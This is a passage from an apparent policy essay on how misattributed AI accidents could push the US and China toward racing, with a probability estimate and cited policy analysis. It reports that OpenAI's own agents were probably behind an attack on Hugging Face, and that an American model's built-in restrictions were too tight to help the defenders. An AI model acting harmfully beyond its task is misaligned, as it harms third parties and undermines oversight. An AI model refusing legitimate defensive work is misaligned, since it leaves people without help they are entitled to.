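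If people mistakenly blame a rival for a share q of large accidents, and respond to those accidents as they would to a revelation, the chance that the first large shock favours racing becomes (a + qb)/(a + b). With the starting rates and q = 0.4, this chance rises from 67 to 80 per cent.

The policies already on offer make this response more likely. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing both concentrate on who may have AI models, and that American restrictions do very little to govern what the technology can do. After an accident with a Chinese model, the most readily available response in Washington would probably be a ban on Chinese models, which would not slow American ones. Such a ban could also deprive defenders of useful tools. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), when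 Hugging Face was under attack in July, it found that an American company's model had too many built-in restrictions to help in its defence, and turned to a Chinese open model that was much more useful.

Quick and credible attribution would reduce the danger. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible, even though it had the agents' records. A government trying to explain a blackout during a military crisis might have less time and no such records.
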